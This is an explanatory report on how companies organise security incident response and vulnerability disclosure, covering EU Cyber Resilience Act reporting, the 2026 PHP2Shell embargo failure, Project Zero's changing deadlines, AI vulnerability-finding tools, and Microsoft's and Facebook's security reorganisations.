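BSIMM's 92% figure for incident response covers firms that "create or interface with" a response function, so the responders may work outside the SSG, in the network security department or a separate PSIRT.

Companies have good reasons to keep incident response and vulnerability handling outside the product teams, wherever else they place them. An outsider who finds a flaw usually doesn't know which team maintains the code, and a report sent to the wrong team may wait for months. A product team also sees only its own product, so if the flaw is in shared code, someone has to check all the other products.

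Regulators deal with the company as a whole. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report certain flaws in software and connected devices within hours. The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including giving users a single point of contact, follow in December 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company files only one notification for each exploited vulnerability, however many subsidiaries it has, and must coordinate internally to do so. The Act also assigns the company to a national authority based on where it mainly makes its decisions about product cybersecurity.

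Product managers have a conflict of interest here too, because a notification may make the product look bad, which gives them a reason to find the evidence of an attack unconvincing. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, recommends agreeing in advance who decides whether to report and who signs off, and recording the basis for each decision, including decisions not to report.

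Product teams know their software better, which is the best argument for giving them more control. That knowledge is a good reason for their engineers to reproduce and fix flaws, but it doesn't help an outsider find the right team or help a company file one consistent notification.

### One flaw in forty products

A hypothetical company has 40 products that all contain the same in-house library for opening ZIP archives. A researcher reports that a malformed archive crashes the company's document viewer. The PSIRT reproduces the crash and, with an engineer from the viewer team, traces it to the library. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on the computer of anyone who opens a malicious archive, so the PSIRT rates it critical.

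The PSIRT finds the 40 products in the inventory and asks each team whether its product opens archives from outside the company. Engineers answer yes for 25 and no for 15, which contain the code but never pass it such a file. The PSIRT spot-checks a few of the 15. Customers install 20 of the 25 affected products, and the company runs the other five as online services.

The library's maintainers write one fix, and the 25 product teams rebuild and test their software with it. The PSIRT plans to release all 25 updates on the same day. If the viewer team released its update first, attackers could compare the viewer's old and new versions, work out the flaw and use it against the other 24 products.

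The company does not have to report anything yet. Under the Act, the reporting deadlines apply to even a critical vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission.

On Tuesday morning, a customer who uses the company's installed accounting program tells the support desk that somebody has broken into the customer's server. The support desk passes the report to the PSIRT, which confirms at 15:00 that the attacker used the ZIP flaw. According to Addleshaw Goddard, European Commission guidance treats a company as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, so the reporting period probably starts at 15:00. On Thursday the company tells customers to switch off archive uploads as a workaround. It releases the fixes the following Monday.

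| Deadline under Article 14 | In this example | What the company must send |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Wednesday, 15:00 | An early warning, including the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | Friday, 15:00 | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and measures that the company has taken or users can take |
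| 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Thursday, two weeks after the workaround | Severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

The 14 days for the final report seem to run from Thursday's workaround, not Monday's fix, because the Act refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure". The Act treats a severe incident affecting a product's security as a separate kind of event, with a final report due within one month of the 72-hour notification.

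The company must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users. This is awkward while the other products have no fix. Addleshaw Goddard describes the duty as risk-based and says it doesn't require public disclosure, so the PSIRT could send customers the workaround without explaining the flaw in the library. If the company doesn't inform users in time, the national response team may do so.

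The company's duties vary by affected product. The Act does not cover online services that users only access, unless they support the functionality of a product it covers. If three of the installed programs are too old for support, the company must still report attacks on them but may not have to fix them. If the attacker also copied personal data, the EU's data protection law may require the company to notify another authority within 72 hours.

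If the library had come from another supplier, the company would still have to report an attack on its own product. It would not have to file a report for products in which attackers could not exploit the flaw or had not done so. From December 2027, the company would also have to tell the supplier about the flaw and share any fix it had written.

Filing takes some preparation too. ENISA lets a company have one primary representative and up to 20 others, each with a personal account. They must enter notifications by hand because the platform has no interface for automated filing yet. Only the person who starts a draft can see it, so a colleague who takes over an early warning may have to begin again. A company that fails to meet these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

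A notification also tells more people about a flaw that may not have a fix. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, the national team that receives the notification normally forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but may delay this in exceptional circumstances. The company should therefore decide within the first 72 hours whether to ask for a delay.

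### More reports for the same number of people

Companies have made it easier for outsiders to report flaws. Black Duck found that a streamlined process for incoming reports was the fastest-growing activity in BSIMM14, with 15 more firms having one than the year before. The activity was still growing in BSIMM16.

Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. A bounty can attract skilled people, but it also rewards people who send many weak reports in the hope that a few will be paid, and AI has made weak reports easy to write.

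Screening vulnerability reports can take a lot of work. According to Daubois, between 1 July and mid-October 2026 PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that did not describe vulnerabilities, were duplicates or couldn't be reproduced, and it still had a backlog. When a reporter sends raw AI output, ruling out a false crash can take as long as confirming a real one.

To keep up, the team uses a restricted OpenAI model, Daybreak Red, to check whether an attack works as claimed and to group reports that share a cause. People still attempt every reproduction, set every severity rating, and write or review every patch. A project that gets its CVE numbers from GitHub may also have to wait even when its fix is ready, because GitHub's review of advisories now takes weeks for some reports. PHP has assigned its own numbers since 2019.

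The greater difficulty in October 2026 was keeping a flaw secret when several people could find it independently. Better tools and more staff can shorten the queue, but they don't help with secrecy.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP released fixes for two critical flaws that the press called PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the more serious one. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data in memory and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could use this to run code without logging in, before the website's own program started.

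The security company Calif reported the flaw on 11 August while auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. PHP's developers then had about ten weeks to repair code that nearly every request uses, without breaking the many extensions that depend on it. Moussouris points out that each new finder also joined the embargo, which made a leak more likely.

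The plan failed on 20 October, two days before the intended release, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. PHP announced that a fix was coming and brought the release forward by a day, though distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack.

Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, published its own packages with the fix at 07:41 UTC the next morning, more than six hours before the planned release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by saying that attackers were already using the flaws. The Foundation called it a unilateral break of the embargo, because attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

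Both sides had a point. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches. But an attempt can fail, and the Foundation had found no working public exploit. A PSIRT can settle this kind of dispute between two product teams at the same company by ordering a common release date, but the PHP project had no such power over Chainguard.

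Lorenc also told The Register that after only a researcher's hint that a PHP bug was coming, his team found the same flaws that night with a frontier AI model. In 2008, Kaminsky could still ask other researchers not to speculate about his DNS flaw, and the details stayed out of public view for 13 days after the patches shipped. If a capable team can now find a flaw within hours of hearing that it exists, PSIRTs should keep embargoes short and have an emergency release ready from the start.

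Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (TechTarget, 2026) attributes such shutdowns to the leaked details and the broken embargo. By 30 October, a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

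In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass hacks is weak evidence that it did, because fast updates and shutdowns may have prevented them. But Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, so attackers probably still had many targets in late October, which gives some support to the view that the industry overreacted. Comparing break-ins at sites that updated at once with those at sites that didn't would help settle the question.

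### Incomplete fixes and stalled decisions

Without an inventory, a company can't tell who needs the fix. InfoQ reports that on the day of the PHP release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. A manager can check for this problem by asking how long the company took to list every affected product in its last serious case. If engineers were still adding products to the list a week later, the inventory is not good enough.

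Another common failure is to fix only the product named in the report. In the ZIP example, the viewer team could have added a check to the viewer and closed the case, leaving 24 products open to attack. A fix can also be too narrow within one product. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found several ways to exploit one PHP flaw, so blocking only the first would have left the others open. The usual sign of this failure is a second report of the same flaw, in another product or by another route, soon after the first fix.

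PHP's security team also had trouble choosing a fix. A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while repairing a different flaw found in an external audit. Whittaker writes that nobody fixed the 2024 bugs because nobody could exploit them. The Foundation, however, says the security team developed several fixes, but each might have broken existing software, created a new way to crash servers or required changes to many extensions. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, and the few people who understood the code had other work. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the security team is now moving to majority decisions.

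So a central team wasn't enough, because nobody on it could impose a decision that had serious drawbacks. A PSIRT should name one person to decide when engineers disagree, and set a deadline after which the dispute goes to someone more senior. If people keep reopening a serious case that has no owner or deadline, that is a sign that nobody has this authority.

A company's failure to learn from its flaws is harder to notice, because each case looks finished. After the ZIP flaw, the central group could add malformed archives to every product's automated tests and search other file-reading code for the same mistake. If it only closes the case, another team may repeat the mistake. Anyone judging a PSIRT can check whether its last ten serious cases led to changes to scanner rules, libraries, tests or anything else outside the affected products. If none did, the company is repairing flaws without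 preventing new ones.

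## Offensive research teams and Google's Project Zero

Some of the outsiders who report flaws to a company's response team work for another large software company. Since July 2014, Google has paid a group of researchers called Project Zero to do this full time. The group does offensive research, meaning it looks for new flaws and attack methods without a particular release to test. It has no authority over the products it studies, so it relies mainly on public deadlines to get vendors (the companies or projects responsible for the software) to fix what it finds.

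### From part-time research to a full-time team

Before 2014, some Google employees spent part of their time looking for flaws in software used across the internet. Chris Evans, who announced Project Zero, credits this work with discoveries such as Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a common encryption library. Its success led Google to hire full-time researchers for Project Zero. Google let them study any software that many people depend on, and develop new defences as well as attacks. Evans was most concerned about zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, because attackers had used them against human rights activists and for industrial espionage.

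Schoen (2022), a member of the team, says individual researchers largely choose their own targets. Most of their early findings were in other companies' products. The team counted more than 1,500 flaws in its first five years, including more than 500 in Microsoft's products, 300 in Apple's and 200 in Adobe's Flash (quoted in Tsai, 2019, *About Project Zero*).

### Why Project Zero says little about what central groups kept

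Project Zero is weak evidence of what central security groups kept, because Google created it as a new function and it mostly examines other companies' software. If Google closed the team, Google's own products would still go through the same design reviews, scans and release checks. The team has lasted twelve years, which shows that a rich company will pay for such research, but not that security groups keep research when they hand other work to product teams.

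The BSIMM surveys support this. The share of firms with a research group barely rose for years before reaching 20% in BSIMM15. The share is probably higher among recently assessed firms. Black Duck counted 11 more firms with a research group in BSIMM14 than in the previous edition, and all 11 must have been among the 32 it had just assessed, so at least a third of those 32 had one. Some may have had a group for years before they joined the survey. But most firms still have no research group to keep, and much of the growth came long after companies had begun to move scanning and code review to developers.

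Oracle's Ethical Hacking Team is closer than Project Zero to a function that a central group might keep, because it attacks Oracle's own products and has a say in the company's coding standards. Project Zero reports flaws in Google products through the same procedure as an outside researcher. If it finds the same mistake at several vendors, it can notify them, publish the details and recommend a better design, but each vendor decides what to change.

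### How the disclosure rule developed

For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish a flaw. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) says slow fixes matter more because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers. The team therefore gave each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then published the technical details, with or without a fix. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the limit was seven days.

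Google's 90-day disclosure deadline soon caused a dispute. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw a couple of days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, as TechRadar's *Defensive Google backs down on security disclosure procedures* recounts. Critics said some flaws lie deep in the code and take a long time to repair, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015). Google kept the deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way and stopped setting deadlines on weekends and US holidays.

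Google (2015) defended the deadline by reporting that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 that the team had both reported and seen fixed since October 2014. The second figure is too favourable because only about four and a half months had passed since the start of October, so the group could not yet include any flaw that took longer than that to fix.

Later changes mostly concerned flaws that vendors had fixed within 90 days. In 2020 the team tried waiting until day 90 to publish the details of these flaws, hoping that vendors would release fixes sooner to give users more time to install them. Willis (2021) reports no significant change in how fast vendors developed fixes. From 2021 the team instead published the details 30 days after a fix, a rule known as "90+30".

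In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting each vulnerability to a vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis, who heads the team, wanted to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip company may have fixed its graphics driver while the phone makers that use it haven't yet passed the fix on to their customers. With an early notice, the phone makers know to expect a fix.

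The team replaced its 90+30 policy on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish every flaw on day 90, whether or not a fix existed, and would no longer offer a grace period. The 90-day limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The early notices continue under the new policy.

Silvanovich's reasons all concern the effects of AI. Language models make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and they let attackers work out an attack from a fix almost immediately, so another month of secrecy after the fix protects few users. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate individually with vendors. The table shows how long after reporting a flaw the team publishes the details under each rule.

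| Vendor releases a fix on | 90+30 rule | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 100, with a grace period under the old rule | Day 120 | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

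For now, the change helps customers of vendors that fix bugs quickly. If a vendor releases a fix on day 20, users have 70 days to install it before the details appear, up from 30 under the old rule. If the vendor takes 85 days, users have only 5 days instead of 30.

Project Zero keeps control of exceptions to its disclosure deadlines. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to delay publication if this would prevent very widespread harm, and it records each case publicly. It has delayed publication five times in twelve years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws whose deadline Google extended to 216 days.

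### How fast vendors fix the flaws

Between 2019 and 2021, Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline, and vendors had fixed 351 of them by the time Schoen published his analysis. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Over the whole period, Linux took 25 days on average, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

The trend looks weaker when broken down by vendor. Apple's average fell by only seven days and Microsoft's by nine, while Google's rose by four. The largest improvement came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that this may reflect a change in which products the researchers studied. The sample is also small, with only 63 flaws in 2021.

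Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix.

For open-source browsers, Schoen could separate the time spent writing a fix from the time spent releasing it. Chrome's developers took about five days on average to write a fix and make it public, and then 25 days to get it to users. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, the averages were 12 and 61 days. Meeting a shorter deadline therefore depends mostly on faster testing and release, which one engineer working faster can't do much about.

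It is harder to establish whether deadlines made vendors faster. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But there was no comparison group, and software companies made many other changes in those years. The team acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people found.

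Project Zero's reporting page for 3 November 2026 lists 57 closed reports from 2026, with an average time of 48 days, and 44 open reports still within their deadline. Apple was responsible for 33 of the open ones. Another six had passed the deadline without a fix.

Of the 57 closed reports, 38 took longer than 30 days. If vendors were no faster in 2028, the team would publish about two-thirds of such flaws before a fix existed. The share could be higher, because the closed reports exclude the slowest cases.

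### How the team changes products it doesn't control

A public deadline makes delay embarrassing, but it can't stop a company from selling the product. Five of the six overdue flaws on the November page were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android. The oldest two had been open for 231 days. According to Project Zero's 2025 page, Google took about 200 days that year to fix each of three flaws in BigWave, one of its own components. A reviewer with a veto could have held back a release until someone fixed the flaws or a senior executive accepted the risk.

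Researchers also help vendors repair flaws. They often suggest a change to the source code, and they check whether the vendor's fix works. Several times they found that the first fix was incomplete or had introduced another flaw. This help gives vendors a reason to cooperate apart from publicity.

Project Zero's larger aim is to persuade vendors to remove whole classes of flaw, and for this it depends entirely on the people who maintain the code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team removes such classes. Much of Chrome is written in C++, which makes it easy for a program to read or write past the end of a block of memory. This often happens because the code stores the block's location and length separately, and a developer forgets to check the length.

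Chrome's engineers are converting such code to a type that keeps the location and the length together. About 97% of the code that Chrome's own developers wrote now compiles without warnings under strict rules against unsafe access. They are also rewriting components with many past flaws, such as image decoders, in Rust, a safer language. Offensive research can show which components these are, but converting the code takes years of work by people who know the product. Google describes this work as the Chrome team's programme, so it is better evidence of how companies remove classes of flaw than of Project Zero's influence.

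The team also shares knowledge that a single vendor would find hard to collect. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, October 2026) compares the emergency repair methods that the team had seen at large vendors. Silvanovich found that writing an urgent fix is usually fast, but testing and delivering it takes longer. One remedy is a feature flag, a server-side switch that Google also uses for launches. Apple used one in 2019 to disable group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop.

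Suppose a messaging app has two video decoders, and attackers start exploiting a flaw in the first. If the developers have already tested both, they can change a setting to switch every user to the second, then repair the first without rushing. Vendors don't have to follow this advice, but those that expect a 30-day deadline in 2028 have a good reason to read it.

### Big Sleep

In November 2024, Project Zero and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. It grew out of Naptime, a project that gave language models specialised tools for finding such flaws. The developers were particularly interested in variants of flaws that vendors had already fixed, because attackers kept finding such variants.

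Big Sleep's first results were modest. ITPro reported that the team tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks, but failed to rediscover one of the flaws Big Sleep had found. The developers still called their results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for that particular program would do at least as well.

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Cloud says that only attackers knew about the flaw and that they were about to use it. Google's threat intelligence staff were tracking the attackers and contributed to the discovery, so it shows what Big Sleep could do with their help. Big Sleep then found twenty flaws in open-source software such as the video tool FFmpeg, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open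 source*.

By 2026 Chrome was running Big Sleep every 24 hours alongside CodeMender, another Google security agent, to check all the changes that developers had submitted. In May the two agents stopped more than 20 flaws, including a critical one, from reaching users. As with code scanning, specialists built the tool and the product's own pipeline now runs it.

Chrome has fixed far more security bugs in total, but Google doesn't say how many of them Big Sleep found. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072, more than the previous 23 versions combined. In early 2026, Chrome's security team built a separate AI system, which found a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. By March, outside researchers had also sent Chrome more bug reports that year than in all of 2025.

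Other organisations have reported similar results. The security company AISLE said its AI system found all twelve flaws that the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL announced in January 2026. Schneier (2026) quotes this claim with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. SecurityWeek reports that Mozilla found more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser with help from an Anthropic model. Product teams can now do much of the searching that used to require rare specialists, which weakens one reason for having a separate research team. A team like Project Zero may still be useful for finding new kinds of attack and for comparing vendors.

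Like Project Zero, Anthropic has researched flaws in other companies' software, where those companies had to release the fixes. An unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). An exploit chain combines several flaws, for example to get from a malicious web page to control of the whole computer. But Anthropic also makes the model, so its tests measure how dangerous its own product might be in an attacker's hands. This gives AI developers a reason to do offensive research beyond those Google had in 2014.

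### Objections to Google's role and to the deadlines

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when it finds flaws in competitors' products and reduces confidence in them. He also worries that the early notices could cause unnecessary panic, because they don't include a flaw's severity.

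Google's main reply is that it treats all vendors equally. iTnews' *Google softens controversial vulnerability disclosure policy* reported that Google put Chrome and Android under the same 90-day rule in 2015. Project Zero says it does not normally share its unpublished reports with other Google teams, so they get no early warning of flaws in software they use. Ian McKellar, a reader of Schneier's blog, replied that half the flaws on the first list of early notices were in Google's own products.

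The overdue Pixel flaws support Google on this point, since a team protecting its employer could have left them off the page. But the team could give every company the same deadline and still choose its targets unfairly. Three-quarters of the open reports in November 2026 concerned Apple, which competes with Google in phones. Technical interest is a plausible explanation, since most of these reports were about image-processing software and the team had reported similar flaws to Samsung and Adobe. Even so, researchers paid by Google are choosing which companies to embarrass.

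The other long-running objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replied in 2025 that it rarely had to do this and that a typical report covered only one link in an exploit chain. It said an attacker who could build the rest could usually find another flaw. The team also argued that defenders need technical details to test fixes and detect attacks, while skilled attackers can already work out the details from the fix.

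That reply is weaker now. If AI has made it much faster to turn information about a flaw into an attack, the details of an unfixed flaw are more useful to attackers than they were in 2025. Shorter deadlines could also make the disclosure of unfixed flaws common. Project Zero's stronger argument today is that attackers may find the flaw themselves while the vendor is working on it. The PHP emergency supports this, since two companies independently reported the same cause on the same day. But the case for a 30-day limit depends heavily on how often attackers rediscover flaws, which nobody knows.

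Vendors raised two less obvious problems when Project Zero consulted them about the new rule. They might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, or a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that an immediate change could harm users, so the limit falls in stages. The team still plans to record whether vendors fix each flaw. Its reporting page should therefore show during 2027 whether the 60-day limit makes vendors fix flaws faster or mostly increases the number of flaws published without a fix.

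## What happened when companies broke up or rebuilt the central group

Google added Project Zero to its existing security work. A reorganisation is better evidence of what a company will leave to its product teams, because executives have to decide where each existing function goes. Microsoft divided its central group in 2014 and Facebook divided its own in 2018, and both later created new central posts. Google gave one large product, the Chrome browser, its own security team.

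### Microsoft divides Trustworthy Computing

By 2014 "Trustworthy Computing" was the name of both the campaign that Gates had started and the Microsoft group that ran the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), penetration testing and the Microsoft Security Response Center. On 18 September 2014 Microsoft announced 2,100 job cuts, part of a plan to cut 18,000 jobs. According to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*, the company cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the group and split up the remaining staff. The engineers went to Cloud and Enterprise, a product division, and the policy staff went to Legal and Corporate Affairs. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft’s Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) describes the result as a separation of the security and privacy teams.

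This ended the stand-alone unit, as Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon* described, but the security functions mostly moved together. According to SecurityWeek, John Lambert, the group's general manager, wrote on Twitter that the SDL, operational security, penetration testing, the response centre and BlueHat (Microsoft's security conference) were "just under a new roof".

Scott Charney, who led the group, explained the change in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014). In 2002 the company had needed a central group to change how it built software, but by 2012 it had specialists throughout its divisions. The old procedures also suited boxed products that shipped every three years, while cloud engineers now tested changes on live services. Charney thought Microsoft still needed some central tools and oversight, but that these were no longer enough. He expected the move to speed up decisions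 and make accountability clearer, and he wrote that nobody should read it as a loss of commitment, because he had designed it himself. His team kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for Operational Security Assurance, a similar programme for running online services.

People outside the Windows and Office reporting lines therefore still owned the SDL. Microsoft's cloud products had less separation, because the head of Cloud and Enterprise now managed both the cloud engineers and the people who set their security rules. An executive with a stake in the release date could therefore end up settling disputes between them. It is hard to know whether this ever changed a decision.

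### The Exchange Online intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public account of Microsoft's security organisation in later years. The Board was a group of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. In May and June 2023, attackers the Board linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

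When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, which is a piece of data that proves who the user is. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. The attackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when they had stolen the key.

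Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but it was still valid more than two years later. Staff had replaced keys of this kind by hand until 2021, when the company stopped doing so after a large cloud outage. It did not finish the automatic system that would have taken over, and it had no alert for keys that were too old.

The key was also meant for consumer accounts and should not have opened government or business mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks allowed it. The company's systems used several libraries to check tokens, which made it harder to apply the same correct check everywhere and complicated the repair.

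The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert it had written for a log that came only with a more expensive licence.

Two of these failures involve work that central groups usually do. The pause in replacing keys was in effect an exception with no expiry date. Engineers who had just been through an outage had good reason to stop a risky manual procedure, but someone not responsible for keeping the service running needed to ask, a few months later, when it would start again. One shared, centrally maintained library prevents the kind of duplication seen in the token libraries.

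The Board blamed Microsoft's priorities. It found that the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 memo and called its security culture inadequate. The 2014 break-up is not among the seven grounds it listed for that conclusion. The Board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. After attackers targeted identity systems in 2009, Google began, where possible, to automate key replacement and to record each token it issued in a database, so that it could recognise any token it had not issued. Microsoft had faced the same threat for as long but had not rebuilt its older systems to meet it.

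A function that had stayed central also performed badly. In September 2023 the Microsoft Security Response Center published a statement that the key had probably leaked in a snapshot of a crashed program's memory. Microsoft soon found that it had no evidence of a snapshot containing the key. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, and customers meanwhile had a wrong idea of their own risk.

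### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, four months before the date of the Board's report. Around the same time, its head of security, Charlie Bell, removed the chief information security officer (CISO) and his deputy. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Hires New CISO in Major Security Shakeup* reports that Igor Tsyganskiy, who had joined the company four months earlier, became CISO.

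In September 2024, after the Board's criticism, Microsoft named 13 deputy CISOs for parts of the business such as Azure, Microsoft 365, AI and gaming, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and created a Cybersecurity Governance Council. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* describes the engineering effort behind the initiative as equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers. Nearly all the work was therefore done outside the council, whose job was to decide what that work had to achieve.

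A deputy CISO can be very close to the product. Mark Russinovich is both a deputy CISO and Azure's chief technology officer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*. He knows Azure better than an outside reviewer could, and he has the seniority to get things changed. He also has a stake in Azure's success, so when a security fix conflicts with a launch, he has an interest in both.

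Microsoft's annual report for the 2026 fiscal year describes the council as a team of deputy CISOs that approves the company's security risk assessment and determines the appropriate level of risk. If it works as described, Azure's deputy cannot decide alone how much risk Azure may run, because colleagues from other divisions have a say. But members of such a council may be lenient with one another, because each will want leniency at some point. Anyone judging the council would want to see which risks in Microsoft's central risk register it had refused to accept.

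Some functions report directly to Tsyganskiy, including all red teams, cyber intelligence and the teams that write security software. The red teams presumably include those that serve Azure and Microsoft 365. Two "operating CISOs" also report to him, one of whom is responsible for security at newly acquired companies. The Board had criticised Microsoft for connecting an acquired company's laptop to its network in 2021 without noticing that attackers had compromised the laptop.

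Tsyganskiy himself reports to the executive in charge of Cloud + AI, so central security sits under someone who also sells cloud services, as it did in the structure Charney designed. Unlike in that structure, the CISO takes part in presentations to the board of directors, which reviews cybersecurity at least four times a year. This gives him some access to people above that executive.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives at their target, three nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the main figures:

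- Login methods that resist phishing protect 99.97% of pairings of a user and a device.
- The company has removed 1.4 million unused apps.
- Default settings stop 83% of build pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources.

Only a group with an inventory of the whole company could produce numbers like these. But Microsoft reported them itself, and they measure controls in place, not attacks that failed. None of the headline figures covers the age of signing keys or the number of token-checking libraries, which were the weak points in 2023.

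The structure has at least stayed in place since one of its leaders, Bell, moved to a programme on engineering quality in February (Microsoft, *Updates in two of our core priorities*, 2026). Five months after the move, Microsoft still said it used the deputy CISOs and the risk register to hold people accountable.

### Facebook does without a security chief

Alex Stamos became Facebook's chief security officer in June 2015. Dark Reading's *Facebook CISO Stamos to Depart from the Social Media Firm* (2018), citing The New York Times, reports that other managers took over his daily duties in December 2017 and that his team shrank from 120 people to three. Fox Business' *Facebook security chief plans to step down*, a Wall Street Journal story, dates the change to January. Most of the team went to Jay Parikh, who ran engineering and infrastructure, and to Guy Rosen, an executive responsible for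 safety and security. Stamos kept the red team.

Facebook's security chief left in August 2018, and the company did not replace him. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018) said this was because Facebook had "embedded" its security engineers, analysts and investigators in its product and engineering teams to deal better with new threats. The company would keep evaluating which structure worked best. A decent argument for embedding them is that many of Facebook's problems at the time, such as foreign propaganda, came from people misusing features that worked as designed, and the engineers who own a feature can change it fastest.

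The reorganisation also followed a dispute over how much to disclose about Russian activity on Facebook. Stamos and other security officials had often wanted to disclose more than the company's more cautious policy team did. The people who spoke to the Journal said the loss of his staff contributed to his decision to leave. Facebook may have both believed in the new structure and been glad to reduce his role.

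"Embedded" seems to have covered two moves. Specialists who joined a product team came under that product's manager. Those who went to Parikh's infrastructure teams probably still served the whole company and didn't report to any one product's manager. *Facebook Undergoes a Major Internal Reorganization. Here’s What’s Changing* (Gray, 2018) describes how Facebook regrouped its product and engineering staff in May 2018 into apps, new platforms and infrastructure, and "central product services". So some security work may have stayed shared, but Facebook clearly gave up having a single executive whose main job was to answer for all security work.

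Later that year the company disclosed a breach that exposed tens of millions of accounts. In 2020 it restructured the teams that wrote attack-detection software and responded to alerts, which displaced more than two dozen people. ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees* cites The New York Times' sources as saying that Facebook had spent two years dissolving its security group. The company said it was investing in automated detection. IANS's *Automation at Facebook making cybersecurity staff redundant* (2020) quotes a tweet in which Rosen replied that the security team had grown substantially over those two years. Both accounts could be right, because a company can add security staff while dissolving its security group.

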